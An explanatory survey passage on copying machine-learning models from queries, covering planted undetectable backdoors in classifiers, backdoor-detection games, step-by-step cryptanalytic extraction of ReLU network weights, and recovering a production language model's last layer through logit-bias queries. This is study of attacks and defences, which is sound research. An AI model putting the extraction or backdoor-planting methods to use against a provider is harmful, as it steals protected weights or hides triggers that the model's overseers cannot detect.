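Some networks are hard to learn even though nobody put a key into them. Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019), in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, studied networks with random weights in which every neuron outputs +1 or −1. If two inputs to a very wide network agree in 95% of their positions, their signals agree in about 86% of positions after one random layer, then 75%, 67%, 61% and 57% after the next four, approaching the 50% expected for unrelated inputs. The agreement falls because each layer changes the cosine c of the angle between the two signals to (2/π) · arcsin(c) on average, which is about 0.64c for small c.

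After many layers, almost any two inputs produce unrelated outputs, and no fixed guess correlates noticeably with the network's answers. Das and colleagues conclude that statistical-query learners cannot efficiently learn such networks once the depth grows faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs. These learners see only noisy averages over the data, and they normally include gradient descent. In their experiments, the best available training methods also did sharply worse as the random networks became deeper. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to other kinds of neurons.

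No one knows whether these networks are hard for every efficient method. Das and colleagues give partial evidence that they are, showing that the outputs behave like independent coin tosses across any n^(1/4) inputs. For n = 10,000 that is only ten inputs, whereas a pseudorandom function must withstand any feasible number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues point out that results about noisy averages do not apply to their method of recovering weights, because it compares exact outputs at chosen points.

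Trained weights are not random. A useful classifier has to give the same label to two slightly different photographs of one dog, rather than separate similar inputs. If its outputs on similar photographs were unrelated, training on some photographs would not have taught it to label others.

The simple structure of natural data is not enough by itself to prove that trained models are easy to copy. Photographs of a single dog from different angles and in different light vary in only a few ways, although each has millions of pixel values. They lie near a low-dimensional manifold, a smooth curve or surface inside a much larger space. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) constructs gently bending curves that pass through exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube. It shows that even networks with one hidden layer can be hard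 to learn on inputs from such a curve.

Kiani and colleagues also show that learning is easy when a manageable number of samples covers the manifold, so that nearly every point has a sample close by. A copier can then predict the network's output at a new point from its output at the nearest sample. But covering a d-dimensional manifold to within a distance ε takes on the order of 1/ε^d samples per unit of volume. With d = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 10^20, so learning that is "efficient" in the formal sense can still be impractical. They think real data probably fall between the easy and hard cases, where they have no proof either way, so neither a provider nor a copier can prove whether a model is hard to copy.

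### Software that runs but cannot be copied

A provider might consider giving customers the whole model in a scrambled form that they can run but not understand. In 2001, Barak and colleagues published a definition of the ideal version. An obfuscator turns a program P into another program that computes the same function, and someone who has the new program can efficiently compute only what they could also efficiently compute by querying P. Even ideal obfuscation would therefore protect a model no better than an API does, and customers who can learn the function from queries could still copy it.

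They also proved that no obfuscator achieves this ideal for every program, assuming that one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. They constructed programs that nobody can reconstruct from queries, but whose source code anyone can recover from any program that computes the same function. Each of these programs outputs its secret when given a program that behaves like itself. Someone who holds an obfuscated version can use it as that input, but someone with only query access has no suitable program to submit, so an API protects these programs better than obfuscation does.

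Quantum mechanics offers another possible way to prevent copying, because in general nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state. Aaronson (2011), in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, asked whether a vendor could sell a quantum state that lets the buyer compute a function but not make more working copies. This is impossible for learnable functions, because the buyer can run the program on the inputs a learning algorithm needs, and the algorithm then produces a new program that the buyer can distribute freely. If the original program is reliable enough, each run disturbs the quantum state by only an exponentially small amount, so the buyer can make all the necessary queries.

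Aaronson proved that learnability is the only obstacle to copy-protecting a function in an idealised setting where everyone can use a certain quantum black box. Ananth and La Placa showed that, without the black box, no scheme can protect every unlearnable function, assuming that Learning with Errors is hard for quantum computers and that a quantum form of computing on encrypted data exists. *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020) describes this result, and *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) calls the functions that can't be protected contrived. Recent schemes still start from functions that nobody can learn from queries, as in *More is Less* (2026).

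Aaronson excluded arrangements in which the customer keeps contacting a server, as with an API. An API keeps the program from the customer without quantum hardware, but a learner needs only the answers, so the same limit applies.

### Adding a key on purpose

A provider could deliberately build a cryptographic secret into a useful model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can add a backdoor as follows:

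1. It creates a pair of keys for digital signatures, a private one for signing and a public one for checking.
2. It adds a circuit to the classifier that treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the classifier's decision. Otherwise the original decision stands.

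If one-way functions exist, nobody without the private key can efficiently find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even if they can read the altered classifier's weights. Seeing other people's doctored applications doesn't help anyone make a new one. Finding a trigger would require forging a signature, so the backdoor has a hardness guarantee that ordinary trained models lack.

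The rest of the model gains no protection. If an efficient method can copy the original classifier from queries, it can also copy the altered one, except for the backdoor. Unless a query happens to contain a valid signature, both classifiers give the same answers, so the method produces the same copy, which handles ordinary applications just as well.

Goldwasser and colleagues also hid backdoors from people who have all the weights and the training data. The company follows a standard training algorithm faithfully but tampers with its random numbers. Detecting the change would require solving a variant of Learning with Errors. The construction works for certain networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay random. It is more fragile in that anyone who sees an application before and after doctoring can subtract one from the other to find the key.

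Kaneko's proof does not apply in either case, because the secret enters through the weights or the random numbers rather than through labelled examples. Training on labels cannot put a cryptographic secret in a model, so a provider who wants one there has to construct it.

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, connects hiding backdoors to learnability. In the paper's game, an attacker chooses a function and then receives a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker must change the function's output on the trigger but may change it on only a tiny fraction of inputs overall. The defender receives a function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

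If the functions are efficiently learnable, the defender can detect the trigger by training several new models on the suspect function's answers to random inputs and having them vote on the input in question. The new models reproduce the common behaviour but usually miss the rare change, so if their vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer, the defender has found the trigger. Learnability is not always necessary. For decision trees and uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check whether the input follows an unusually long path through the tree.

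Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of polynomial size. They assume one-way functions and a weaker form of obfuscation, which only guarantees that if two programs compute the same function, their scrambled versions are infeasible to tell apart. Their attacker starts with a scrambled pseudorandom function and flips its output on the trigger. The defender cannot detect the flip because predicting the correct output requires the key. But a defender can check a useful classifier without a key. If it labels an obvious dog as a fox, a newly trained copy will probably disagree.

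A provider could also mix pseudorandomness into the useful answers. Suppose the loan service reverses its decision on 5% of applications, chosen by a pseudorandom function. No efficient copier could agree with the service on much more than 95% of applications, but a copier has no reason to want the reversed decisions. To anyone without the key, they look like random errors. Kaneko cites a classical result that random errors at rate η multiply the number of examples a learner needs by 1/(1 − 2η)², provided training can still find the best-fitting model. At 5%, the learner needs about 23% more examples. The copy could be more accurate than the service, whose paying customers would still receive the reversed decisions.

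## How are the exact weights of small networks recovered from queries?

A copier can recover the weights of a small ReLU network by finding the inputs at which its neurons switch on or off. The recovered neurons may be scaled or ordered differently from the originals, but no query can detect these differences, so this is called functionally equivalent extraction. The first attacks needed high-precision raw scores. Later ones use only labels, but so far they have worked only on a small scale or with some inside information about the network.

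### Reading weights from kinks

A ReLU neuron is on if the sum of its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias is positive. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is linear, so equal steps in the input change the output by equal amounts. When a neuron switches, the output has a kink, where its slope changes abruptly. Carlini and colleagues call an input where some neuron's sum is exactly zero a critical point.

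Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x1, x2) = 3·ReLU(x1 + 2x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The first neuron switches between off and on at the line x1 + 2x2 = 1, and the second at the line x1 = x2. A copier who knows the architecture but none of the numbers can recover them in six steps.

1. Find a kink. The copier holds x1 at 0 and varies x2. Around x2 = 0.1 the output stays at 0, and around x2 = 1 it rises by 6 for each unit of x2. The slopes differ, so a neuron must switch somewhere in between. If the copier extends both straight lines, they meet at x2 = 0.5. A query at (0, 0.5) returns 0, as both lines predict, so the kink is there. Had there been several kinks in the interval, the answer would normally have disagreed with the prediction, and the copier would have searched smaller intervals.
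2. Measure the kink in each direction. For a small step, the copier computes f(x + step) + f(x − step) − 2f(x). This second difference is zero wherever the function is linear. At (0, 0.5), a step of e along x1 gives 3e: the forward step raises the first neuron's sum from 0 to e, which adds 3e to the output, and the backward step leaves the neuron off. A step of e along x2 gives 6e. The neuron's two weights therefore have sizes in the ratio 1 to 2.
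3. Compare the signs of the two weights. A step of e along both inputs at once gives 9e, the sum of 3e and 6e, so the weights have the same sign. With opposite signs they would have partly cancelled and given 3e.
4. Find the bias. The neuron's sum must be zero at (0, 0.5). With weights 1 and 2, the bias must be −1.
5. Find the side on which the neuron is on. The same measurements on the line x1 = x2 show that the second neuron's weights are equal in size and opposite in sign. The copier can therefore move along the diagonal, which leaves x1 − x2 unchanged and affects only the first neuron. From (1, 0), where the output is −1, a move to (0.9, −0.1) changes nothing, but a move to (1.1, 0.1) raises the output to −0.1. So the first neuron is on where x1 + 2x2 is greater than 1. A similar test settles the second neuron.
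6. Peel off the layer. The copier can now compute both neurons' outputs for any input, and only the last, linear layer is unknown. At (0, 0.5) both neurons output 0 and f is 0, so the last layer has no bias. At (1, 0) the neurons output 0 and 1 and f is −1. At (0, 1) they output 1 and 0 and f is 3. The last layer's weights are therefore 3 and −1.

Steps 2 to 4 give the neuron's weights and bias up to an unknown factor. Researchers call this result the neuron's signature. The next layer's weights can compensate for the factor's size, but its sign matters because ReLU(x1 + 2x2 − 1) and ReLU(−x1 − 2x2 + 1) have kinks along the same line and are nonzero on opposite sides of it. Finding the sign is therefore a separate task, called sign recovery, which is step 5.

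### Why the same idea fails against a good cipher

The method is a form of differential cryptanalysis, a standard attack on block ciphers. These ciphers encrypt fixed-size blocks of data in repeated rounds. Cryptanalysts encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and study how the difference passes through the rounds. A network's layers correspond to the rounds, and its ReLUs to the S-boxes, small fixed tables that are the only nonlinear part of a cipher such as AES. In both cases the attacker knows the nonlinear part and tries to find secret numbers in the rest.

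*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) identifies the most important difference between ciphers and ReLU networks. Changing even one bit of a cipher's input changes how its nonlinear parts behave, and designers make sure that the change spreads to many S-boxes. But a small enough change to a ReLU network's input switches no neuron on or off, which is why the copier in the example could study one neuron while the other's contribution cancelled out.

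The two fields also have different standards for a successful attack. A cipher counts as broken once an attacker can distinguish its output from random noise. A network's outputs don't look random, so Carlini and colleagues consider an attack interesting only if it reveals weights.

### Deeper layers

After peeling off the first layer, the copier repeats the procedure on the second, but several things get harder.

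A search along a line finds kinks from every layer, and a single kink is not enough to tell which layer it came from. Carlini and colleagues ran the first-layer calculation at many kinks and kept the signatures that appeared more than once, because they expected kinks from deeper neurons to give results that would never match.

The copier also can't set the second layer's inputs directly. In the example, it could change x1 and leave x2 alone, but it can change the second layer's inputs only through the first layer. It therefore takes steps in random directions, calculates how each one changes the first layer's outputs, and solves a system of linear equations for the second-layer weights. On average, half of the first-layer neurons are off at any kink, and the copier learns nothing there about the weights attached to them, so it has to combine partial signatures from different kinks. Suppose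 one kink gives (2, 4, ?, 6, ?) and another gives (1, 2, ?, ?, 5). The first two entries are in the same proportion, so the kinks probably belong to the same neuron, and together they give (1, 2, ?, 3, 5). To find the missing entry, the copier needs a kink of that neuron where the third input is on.

Signs are also harder to recover, because step 5 requires a move that changes one neuron and holds all the others fixed. Such a move is generally impossible when a layer has more neurons than the network has inputs. For these layers, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs, so each extra neuron doubled the work.

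Finally, rounding errors build up from layer to layer. The copier subtracts nearly equal numbers, which leaves an error of about 10^−6 in the first layer's weights. By the second layer the error can reach 10^−4, enough to prevent recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues reduced these errors by finding more kinks for each neuron and using them to correct its weights before moving to the next layer.

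Their largest network had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 parameters (weights and biases). They extracted it in under an hour with 2^21.5 queries, about three million. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2^−25, or about 0.00000003, on any input in the tested range. The largest error in any individual weight was about 0.0000000014, compared with 0.29 for an earlier method that Jagielski and colleagues applied to a network of the same shape.

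The deeper networks in the 2020 tests were much smaller. One with two hidden layers had 4,020 parameters and took about 370,000 queries to recover, and one with three hidden layers had 1,110 parameters. In every test the network used ReLU activations and 64-bit arithmetic, and the copier knew its architecture, could submit any real numbers as inputs, and saw the complete output.

### A bottleneck in the wrong place

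Sign recovery seemed to be the main obstacle to extracting larger networks, since a layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 possible combinations of signs. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) found a way to avoid searching through them all. Their main technique, the neuron wiggle, starts at a critical point of one neuron. The copier nudges the input in a direction chosen to affect that neuron much more than the others in its layer, then in the opposite direction. The output usually changes less on the side where the neuron is off, because its ReLU blocks the change. Other neurons can hide this effect at any one point, so the copier repeats the test at 200 points and chooses the sign that most of them indicate.

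With this and two related techniques, they found the signs in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. This took about half an hour on a 256-core computer, but they assumed the signatures were already known and did not run the earlier steps.

In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) combined both stages in one program and found that recovering signatures now took almost all the time. Sign recovery took as little as 0.002% of the total in larger models. The program extracted a network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, however, it had recovered only six of the 16 signatures in the fourth layer after 36 hours, and none in the eighth.

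Foerster and colleagues also found that the number of correct signs stopped rising after about 15 to 25 votes per neuron, and some neurons remained uncertain however many points the copier tried. One wrong sign makes signature recovery fail in the next layer, so they tried both signs for each uncertain neuron and discarded the combinations that led to errors later. They never had more than ten such neurons, so there were at most 2^10 combinations to try.

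The training data also made a large difference. In networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, recovering the second layer's signatures took an average of 135 seconds when the network was trained on random data. When it was trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the average was 496 or 4,650 seconds, depending on the random choices in training. Foerster and colleagues attribute the slowdown to neurons that rarely switch on in networks trained on real data, because the kinks of these neurons are hard to find. They also say that all the tests in 2020 used networks trained on random data, although the abstract of the 2020 paper describes its 100,000-parameter network as trained on MNIST. If they are right, those tests understate the difficulty for realistic networks.

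### The first complete attack on eight layers

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, traced the failure in deeper layers to two errors in the original method.

The first error arises when the equations for a neuron's weights have infinitely many solutions, because the original method may then return a wrong one. Suppose that at some kink, three neurons are active in the second layer but only two in the first. Everything the second layer receives then depends on two numbers, so its three active outputs can't vary independently, and the equations for a third-layer neuron have no unique solution. A deeper network is more likely to have a layer with too few active neurons. In a network with eight layers of eight neurons, only about 6% of the kinks in the fourth layer gave a unique solution.

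Liu and colleagues kept all the possible solutions from each kink and looked for solutions shared by two kinks. This let them use at least 90% of the kinks in the layer they were attacking.

The second error was assuming that kinks from deeper neurons never give matching signatures. Liu and colleagues showed that they can match when, at both kinks, the same neurons are on between the target layer and the deeper neuron. The copier may then mistake a deeper neuron for one in the target layer. To detect this, Liu and colleagues follow the surface on which the neuron switches. If the surface has a bend that no neuron recovered so far accounts for, the neuron belongs to a deeper layer. This test misses some cases, so they also discard signatures that have many gaps or are supported by unusually few kinks.

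They combined these changes with a more reliable way of finding signs and ran the whole attack using only queries and answers. The attack recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The copy's relative error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space.

These networks are deep but very narrow. They have about 6,800 and 25,100 parameters, more than 90% of which are in the first layer, the easiest to recover. Each later hidden layer has only 72 parameters. Wider layers make false matches rarer but slow the search for shared solutions. The result therefore does not show that the attack would be practical on a network with hundreds of neurons per layer.

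### Recovering weights from labels alone

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues listed returning only the top label as a promising defence and wrote that it would easily stop their attack. A copier can't compute second differences without scores, but it can still find the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the answer changes from one label to another. The shape of this boundary contains information about the weights.

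Suppose the example network outputs "yes" when f is greater than 1 and "no" otherwise. The boundary between the two outputs is the line x1 + 2x2 = 4/3 where x1 is less than x2, and the line 2x1 + 7x2 = 4 where x1 is greater than x2. These lines meet at (4/9, 4/9), so the boundary bends where it crosses the second neuron's switching line, x1 = x2.

The 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues uses such bends instead of kinks. It is easiest to picture with three inputs, where the boundary is a surface made of flat pieces and each first-layer neuron turns on or off as the input crosses a plane.

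1. The copier takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them until it has located a point on the boundary.
2. It finds a second boundary point nearby and continues in the same direction until the labels show that the boundary has turned away.
3. It measures the slant of the boundary on each side of the bend. The two flat pieces meet in a line, which lies in the neuron's switching plane.
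4. It looks for another bend from the same neuron. One line leaves the plane free to rotate around it, but two different lines fix the plane and therefore the signature.

Lines from two different neurons rarely lie in a common plane, so the copier can work out which bends come from the same neuron. As in the raw-output setting, it then removes the layer's effect and moves on to the next layer.

To find a neuron's sign, the copier starts at one of the neuron's bends and measures the distance in each direction to the next bend caused by a later layer. On the side where the neuron is active, it adds to the changes that reach later layers, so their neurons tend to switch sooner. The shorter distance therefore usually marks the active side. For some neurons the evidence is weak. If 55% of trials point to the correct side, the copier needs about 1,000 trials to be 99% confident.

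In the example network, the first neuron is on along the whole boundary, so it never causes a bend. The copier therefore cannot find that neuron's weights, even though it can reproduce every "yes" and "no". Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this exception but consider it unlikely in a normally trained network that wasn't built to resist their attack.

They tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with four hidden layers, 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. The previous hard-label attack had handled at most four hidden neurons. But the test used several shortcuts that a real copier could not take:

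- The program calculated the slant of the boundary from the network's own formula, which requires the weights, instead of measuring it with label queries.
- It skipped the sorting of bends by neuron. With about a million bends, comparing every pair would have taken weeks.
- When recovering each layer, it assumed that all earlier layers were already perfectly known.

With these shortcuts, recovering the signatures took about 16 hours and recovering the signs took about 8.5 hours on a 256-core machine. The experiment supports the claim that a decision boundary can reveal nearly a million weights. However, Carlini and colleagues did not recover the weights from labels alone, and they left a complete implementation to future work.

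### Neurons that never switch

The 2024 attack takes polynomial time only if the copier can find bends for every neuron without too many queries. Ito and colleagues tested this on networks with 20 layers, 256 neurons per hidden layer and reasonable accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For the neurons least likely to switch in each layer, the probability of being in the rarer state fell exponentially with depth. The number of bends the attack found for a neuron was roughly proportional to its chance of switching. If a neuron turns off for only one random input in a billion, a copier with a million queries will probably never see it turn off.

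A neuron that is always off can be ignored when recovering the weights because it never affects the output, but one that is always on contributes to every output. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected always-on neurons to cause little trouble, since a ReLU that is always on is just a linear function, which the next layer's weights can absorb. They also found no always-on neurons in their trained networks, which had eight hidden layers.

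Ito and colleagues showed why ignoring these neurons is a problem when the copier works layer by layer. To recover the tenth layer, for example, it must calculate the ninth layer's output, which will be wrong if one active neuron is missing. In their experiments, finding more bends reduced this error at first, but the improvement then levelled off.

The copier can recover an always-on neuron's weights from bends in the next layer. The neuron has no visible switching point of its own, but its output affects where the neurons after it switch. If there are several always-on neurons, the copier recovers a combination of their weights. It then includes the result in the copy without a ReLU. The copy is correct as long as the always-on neurons stay on and the always-off ones stay off. In tests on a fourth layer with 1, 2 and 13 always-on neurons, the method recovered the right combinations almost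 exactly.

Ito and colleagues call both their attack and the original "entirely theoretical". Both attacks assume the copier can locate bends without numerical error, but real errors accumulate from layer to layer. The researchers leave open whether a copier could reliably extract such networks in practice.

The table compares the main experiments whose sizes are given above. The largest networks are the ones on which nobody ran the full attack.

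| Attack | Output used | Hidden layers | Parameters | What the experiment ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Raw scores | 1 layer of 128 | About 100,000 | Full attack |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Raw scores | 40 and 20 | 4,020 | Full attack |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Raw scores | 8 layers of 256 | About 1.2 million | Sign recovery only |
| Liu and colleagues | Raw scores | 8 layers of 8 | About 6,800 and 25,100 | Full attack |
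| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | 3 layers of 256, 1 of 64 | 935,370 | Separate steps, with inside access |

### Why this does not reach large language models

These attacks depend on conditions that a language model behind an API does not meet, but other methods have recovered part of the weights of some commercial language models.

The first obstacle is that a copier can't make tiny changes to a language model's input, such as moving x1 by e in the example. The copier can only replace one token with another from a fixed list. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, which the copier can't adjust directly. Replacing a token changes many of these numbers at once and will usually affect many neurons, so the copier can't isolate a single switch. Even an image classifier would be harder to attack if its API accepted only ordinary image files, in which each pixel value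 is a whole number from 0 to 255.

Limited precision hinders the attacks even if the copier can choose its inputs freely. The attacks use 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits, but language models commonly run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. With e = 0.001, the second difference of 3e in the example would be 0.003, too small to show up in an output near 1. A larger step would produce a larger difference, but in a big network it would also cross the kinks of many other neurons.

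Most services return sampled text, so a copier has to estimate probabilities from repeated queries, and the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of repetitions. Measuring a probability near 50% to within one millionth would take about 250 billion samples for a single input, and the copier would need such measurements at several inputs for every kink.

Language models also contain attention layers, which multiply quantities computed from different tokens, so the model's output is not piecewise linear even if every neuron uses ReLU. Many language models replace ReLU with a smooth function, which has no kinks. Carlini and colleagues say the 2020 attack's only fundamental assumption is that the network uses ReLU or a similar piecewise linear function. Smooth functions therefore defeat this attack, but they do not necessarily hide the weights. In 1994 Charles Fefferman proved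 that the complete set of outputs of a network with smooth sigmoid neurons determines its architecture and weights, apart from the unavoidable symmetries. His proof did not give a practical way to find them.

Scale would be a problem even without the other obstacles. The 2020 attack used about 30 queries per parameter on its largest network, which had 100,000 parameters and only one hidden layer. At the same rate, a model with 100 billion parameters would take three trillion queries, each answered at full precision. The real number is probably much higher, because the experiments on deeper networks show that the number of queries needed rises steeply with depth.

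## What do a language model's output probabilities reveal?

The last layer of a language model is much easier to recover than the layers before it, because it is linear and a customer can see its outputs almost directly. With enough logits, the customer can work out the model's width and recover the last layer's weights up to a linear change of coordinates. Theorists have also found efficient methods for copying certain idealised language models in their entirety, but real models don't fit the assumptions closely enough for the proofs to apply.

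### Why the logits fit into a small space

A language model turns the text so far into a list of d numbers called the hidden state, where d is the model's hidden dimension. The last layer stores a list of d weights for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching weight and adds up the products to get the token's logit. The vocabulary is usually much larger than d. LLaMA 65B, for example, has a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

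Take a model with only five tokens and a hidden dimension of two. The table shows the logits for three prompts.

| Token | Weights | Prompt A, hidden state (2, 1) | Prompt B, hidden state (1, 3) | Prompt C, hidden state (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| cat | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| fox | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| owl | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| bee | (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | −4 |

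Suppose a customer has seen all five logits for A and B, but only those of "dog" and "cat" for C, which are 3 and −1. These equal twice A's logits minus B's. The same combination must hold for the other tokens, so the customer can predict that C's logits are 2 for "fox", 7 for "owl" and −4 for "bee". The five logits always lie in a plane because the two numbers in the hidden state determine them all. In general, the logits of a model with hidden dimension d lie in a space of at most d dimensions.

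Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this fact in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to measure the hidden dimension of models they could only query. The customer collects all the logits for more than d prompts, puts each prompt's logits in a column of a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values. These measure how far the columns spread out in perpendicular directions, and the number of nonzero values is normally the hidden dimension. For the three columns above, the singular values are 9.84, 6.10 and 0, so the hidden dimension is 2. In practice, rounding turns the zeros into small numbers, so the customer looks for a sudden drop in the values.

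The same calculation gives the last layer's weights in different coordinates. In the small example, the columns for A and B are enough, and they give (2, 1) for "dog", (1, 3) for "cat" and (3, 4) for "fox". Each pair is the token's true weights multiplied by the same unknown 2 × 2 matrix. That matrix cannot be determined from queries, because a model whose earlier layers used the new coordinates would produce exactly the same logits.

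Log-probabilities work just as well as logits. Subtracting their average over all tokens removes each prompt's unknown constant, and the resulting vectors still lie in a space of at most d dimensions.

### What the 2024 attack recovered

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six open models, whose true weights they could check. For five of them, the estimated width was within one of the correct value. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, which they found was because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The typical error in the recovered weights was at most 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for random weights.

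No commercial API was known to return all the logits. But OpenAI's API showed the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a "logit bias" to make chosen tokens more or less likely. A customer could add a large bias to four unlikely tokens, which lifted them into the top five beside the token that was normally most likely. Subtracting the bias then gave the true difference between each of the four tokens' logits and that token's logit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. Measuring only the model's width, d, takes fewer queries because the customer needs the logits of only slightly more than d tokens.

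With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that were on sale in January 2024.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

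OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish two of them. The researchers chose not to extract the last layer of the models with estimated costs, to keep the weights secure.

Carlini and colleagues recovered nothing from the earlier layers, which hold most of a large model's weights. In LLaMA 65B, the last layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. They saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, because the rest of the network is not linear, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. The width gives a rough idea of a model's size. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) and estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo had a width of 4,096. The drop in their singular values indicated a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but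 they suspected that some corrupted outputs had inflated the figure, since widths are usually powers of two. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, although a model that uses only some of its weights for each token could have many more.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The attack can still work without log-probabilities if customers can set a logit bias. A customer can raise the bias on a token until it becomes the model's top choice, and the bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the top one. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit. Finlayson and colleagues add that once someone has mapped the space of possible outputs, a customer needs the logits of only d tokens for each new prompt, just as "dog" and "cat" were enough in the example. Customers can also share the map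 with others.

Providers often store weights as 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, and probably only one choice of coordinates would turn all the recovered weights into such numbers. Finding that choice would give the copier the exact last layer. Carlini and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard in general and resembles the problems behind a class of public-key cryptosystems. But nobody chose a trained model's weights to make the problem hard, so this case could be easy.

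### Signatures that identify a model

Two models almost never share an output space, so the space can serve as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues compared one output from a small model, pythia-70m, with the output spaces of many models. The output fitted only the space of the training checkpoint that produced it, not those of the checkpoints immediately before and after. Customers could use this to notice when a provider changes its model. If the logits for a prompt change but the space does not, the provider may have altered its hidden instructions or retrained only some of the layers. If the space changes too, the last layer is different.

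This signature is easy to forge. In the example with five tokens, anyone who knows the logits for A and B can add them to get (3, 4, 7, 2, 1), which lies in the right plane even if the model never produced it. A second constraint makes forgery harder. Almost all current language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer. With a hidden dimension of two, the rescaled states lie on a circle, which the last layer stretches into an ellipse within the plane. The sum of two genuine outputs would not normally lie on this ellipse.

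Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, tested this on four open models. Each model's outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to any other model's. The only known way to forge the signature is to work out the ellipse from genuine outputs, which takes on the order of d³ log d queries and d⁶ steps of computation for a model with hidden dimension d. They did this for a model with a hidden dimension of 64, but at 4,096, d⁶ is about 70 billion times larger. According to *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), fitting the ellipse would also reveal more about the last layer, by narrowing the unknown change of coordinates to a rotation or reflection.

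Finlayson and colleagues suggest using the ellipse like a secret key for authenticating messages. A provider would share it with a trusted auditor, who could then check whether an output came from the model. But the scheme has no reduction proving that forging outputs is at least as hard as some problem believed to be hard. The known attack takes only polynomial time, and they say they cannot rule out a more efficient one.

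*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) points out that a forger might be able to produce a single acceptable output without finding the ellipse's parameters, and the evidence so far shows only that those parameters are hard to find. The paper proposes another signature, based on the order in which a model ranks its tokens. A small hidden dimension limits which orders can occur. With five tokens and a hidden dimension of two, each of the ten pairs of tokens ties along a line through the origin. These lines divide the plane into at most 20 sectors, so the model can produce at most 20 of the 120 possible orders. Any change to the weights changes this signature completely, but here too it is unknown whether individual outputs can be forged.

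Neither signature prevents copying. A student trained on a model's answers has its own last layer and therefore its own signature.

### Learning a whole model from queries

The last layer shows only how a model scores the next token. To copy the whole model, a customer must also learn how the opening of a text affects everything that might follow it. Theorists study this problem by treating a language model as a probability distribution over texts of T tokens, whatever network computes it.

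A language model's output probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every opening and a column for every continuation, where each entry is the probability that the model follows that opening with that continuation. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, say that a model has rank r if no such table has rank above r, so that r rows are enough to express all the others as linear combinations. For example, suppose a text generator is always in either a formal or a casual state and carries nothing else forward from one word to the next. Every row is then a mixture of two rows, one for each state, so the rank is at most two. Such a generator is a hidden Markov model, which early language software often used.

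Liu and Moitra proved that a customer can efficiently copy any low-rank model by submitting openings and receiving random continuations, without seeing any probabilities. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length T and 1/ε. The copy is within ε of the original in total variation distance, so the two models' probabilities for any set of texts differ by at most ε. Their algorithm finds a few openings that can be combined to represent the rest, and it updates the combination as the text grows. It also corrects the combination at every step, because small errors would otherwise multiply from token to token.

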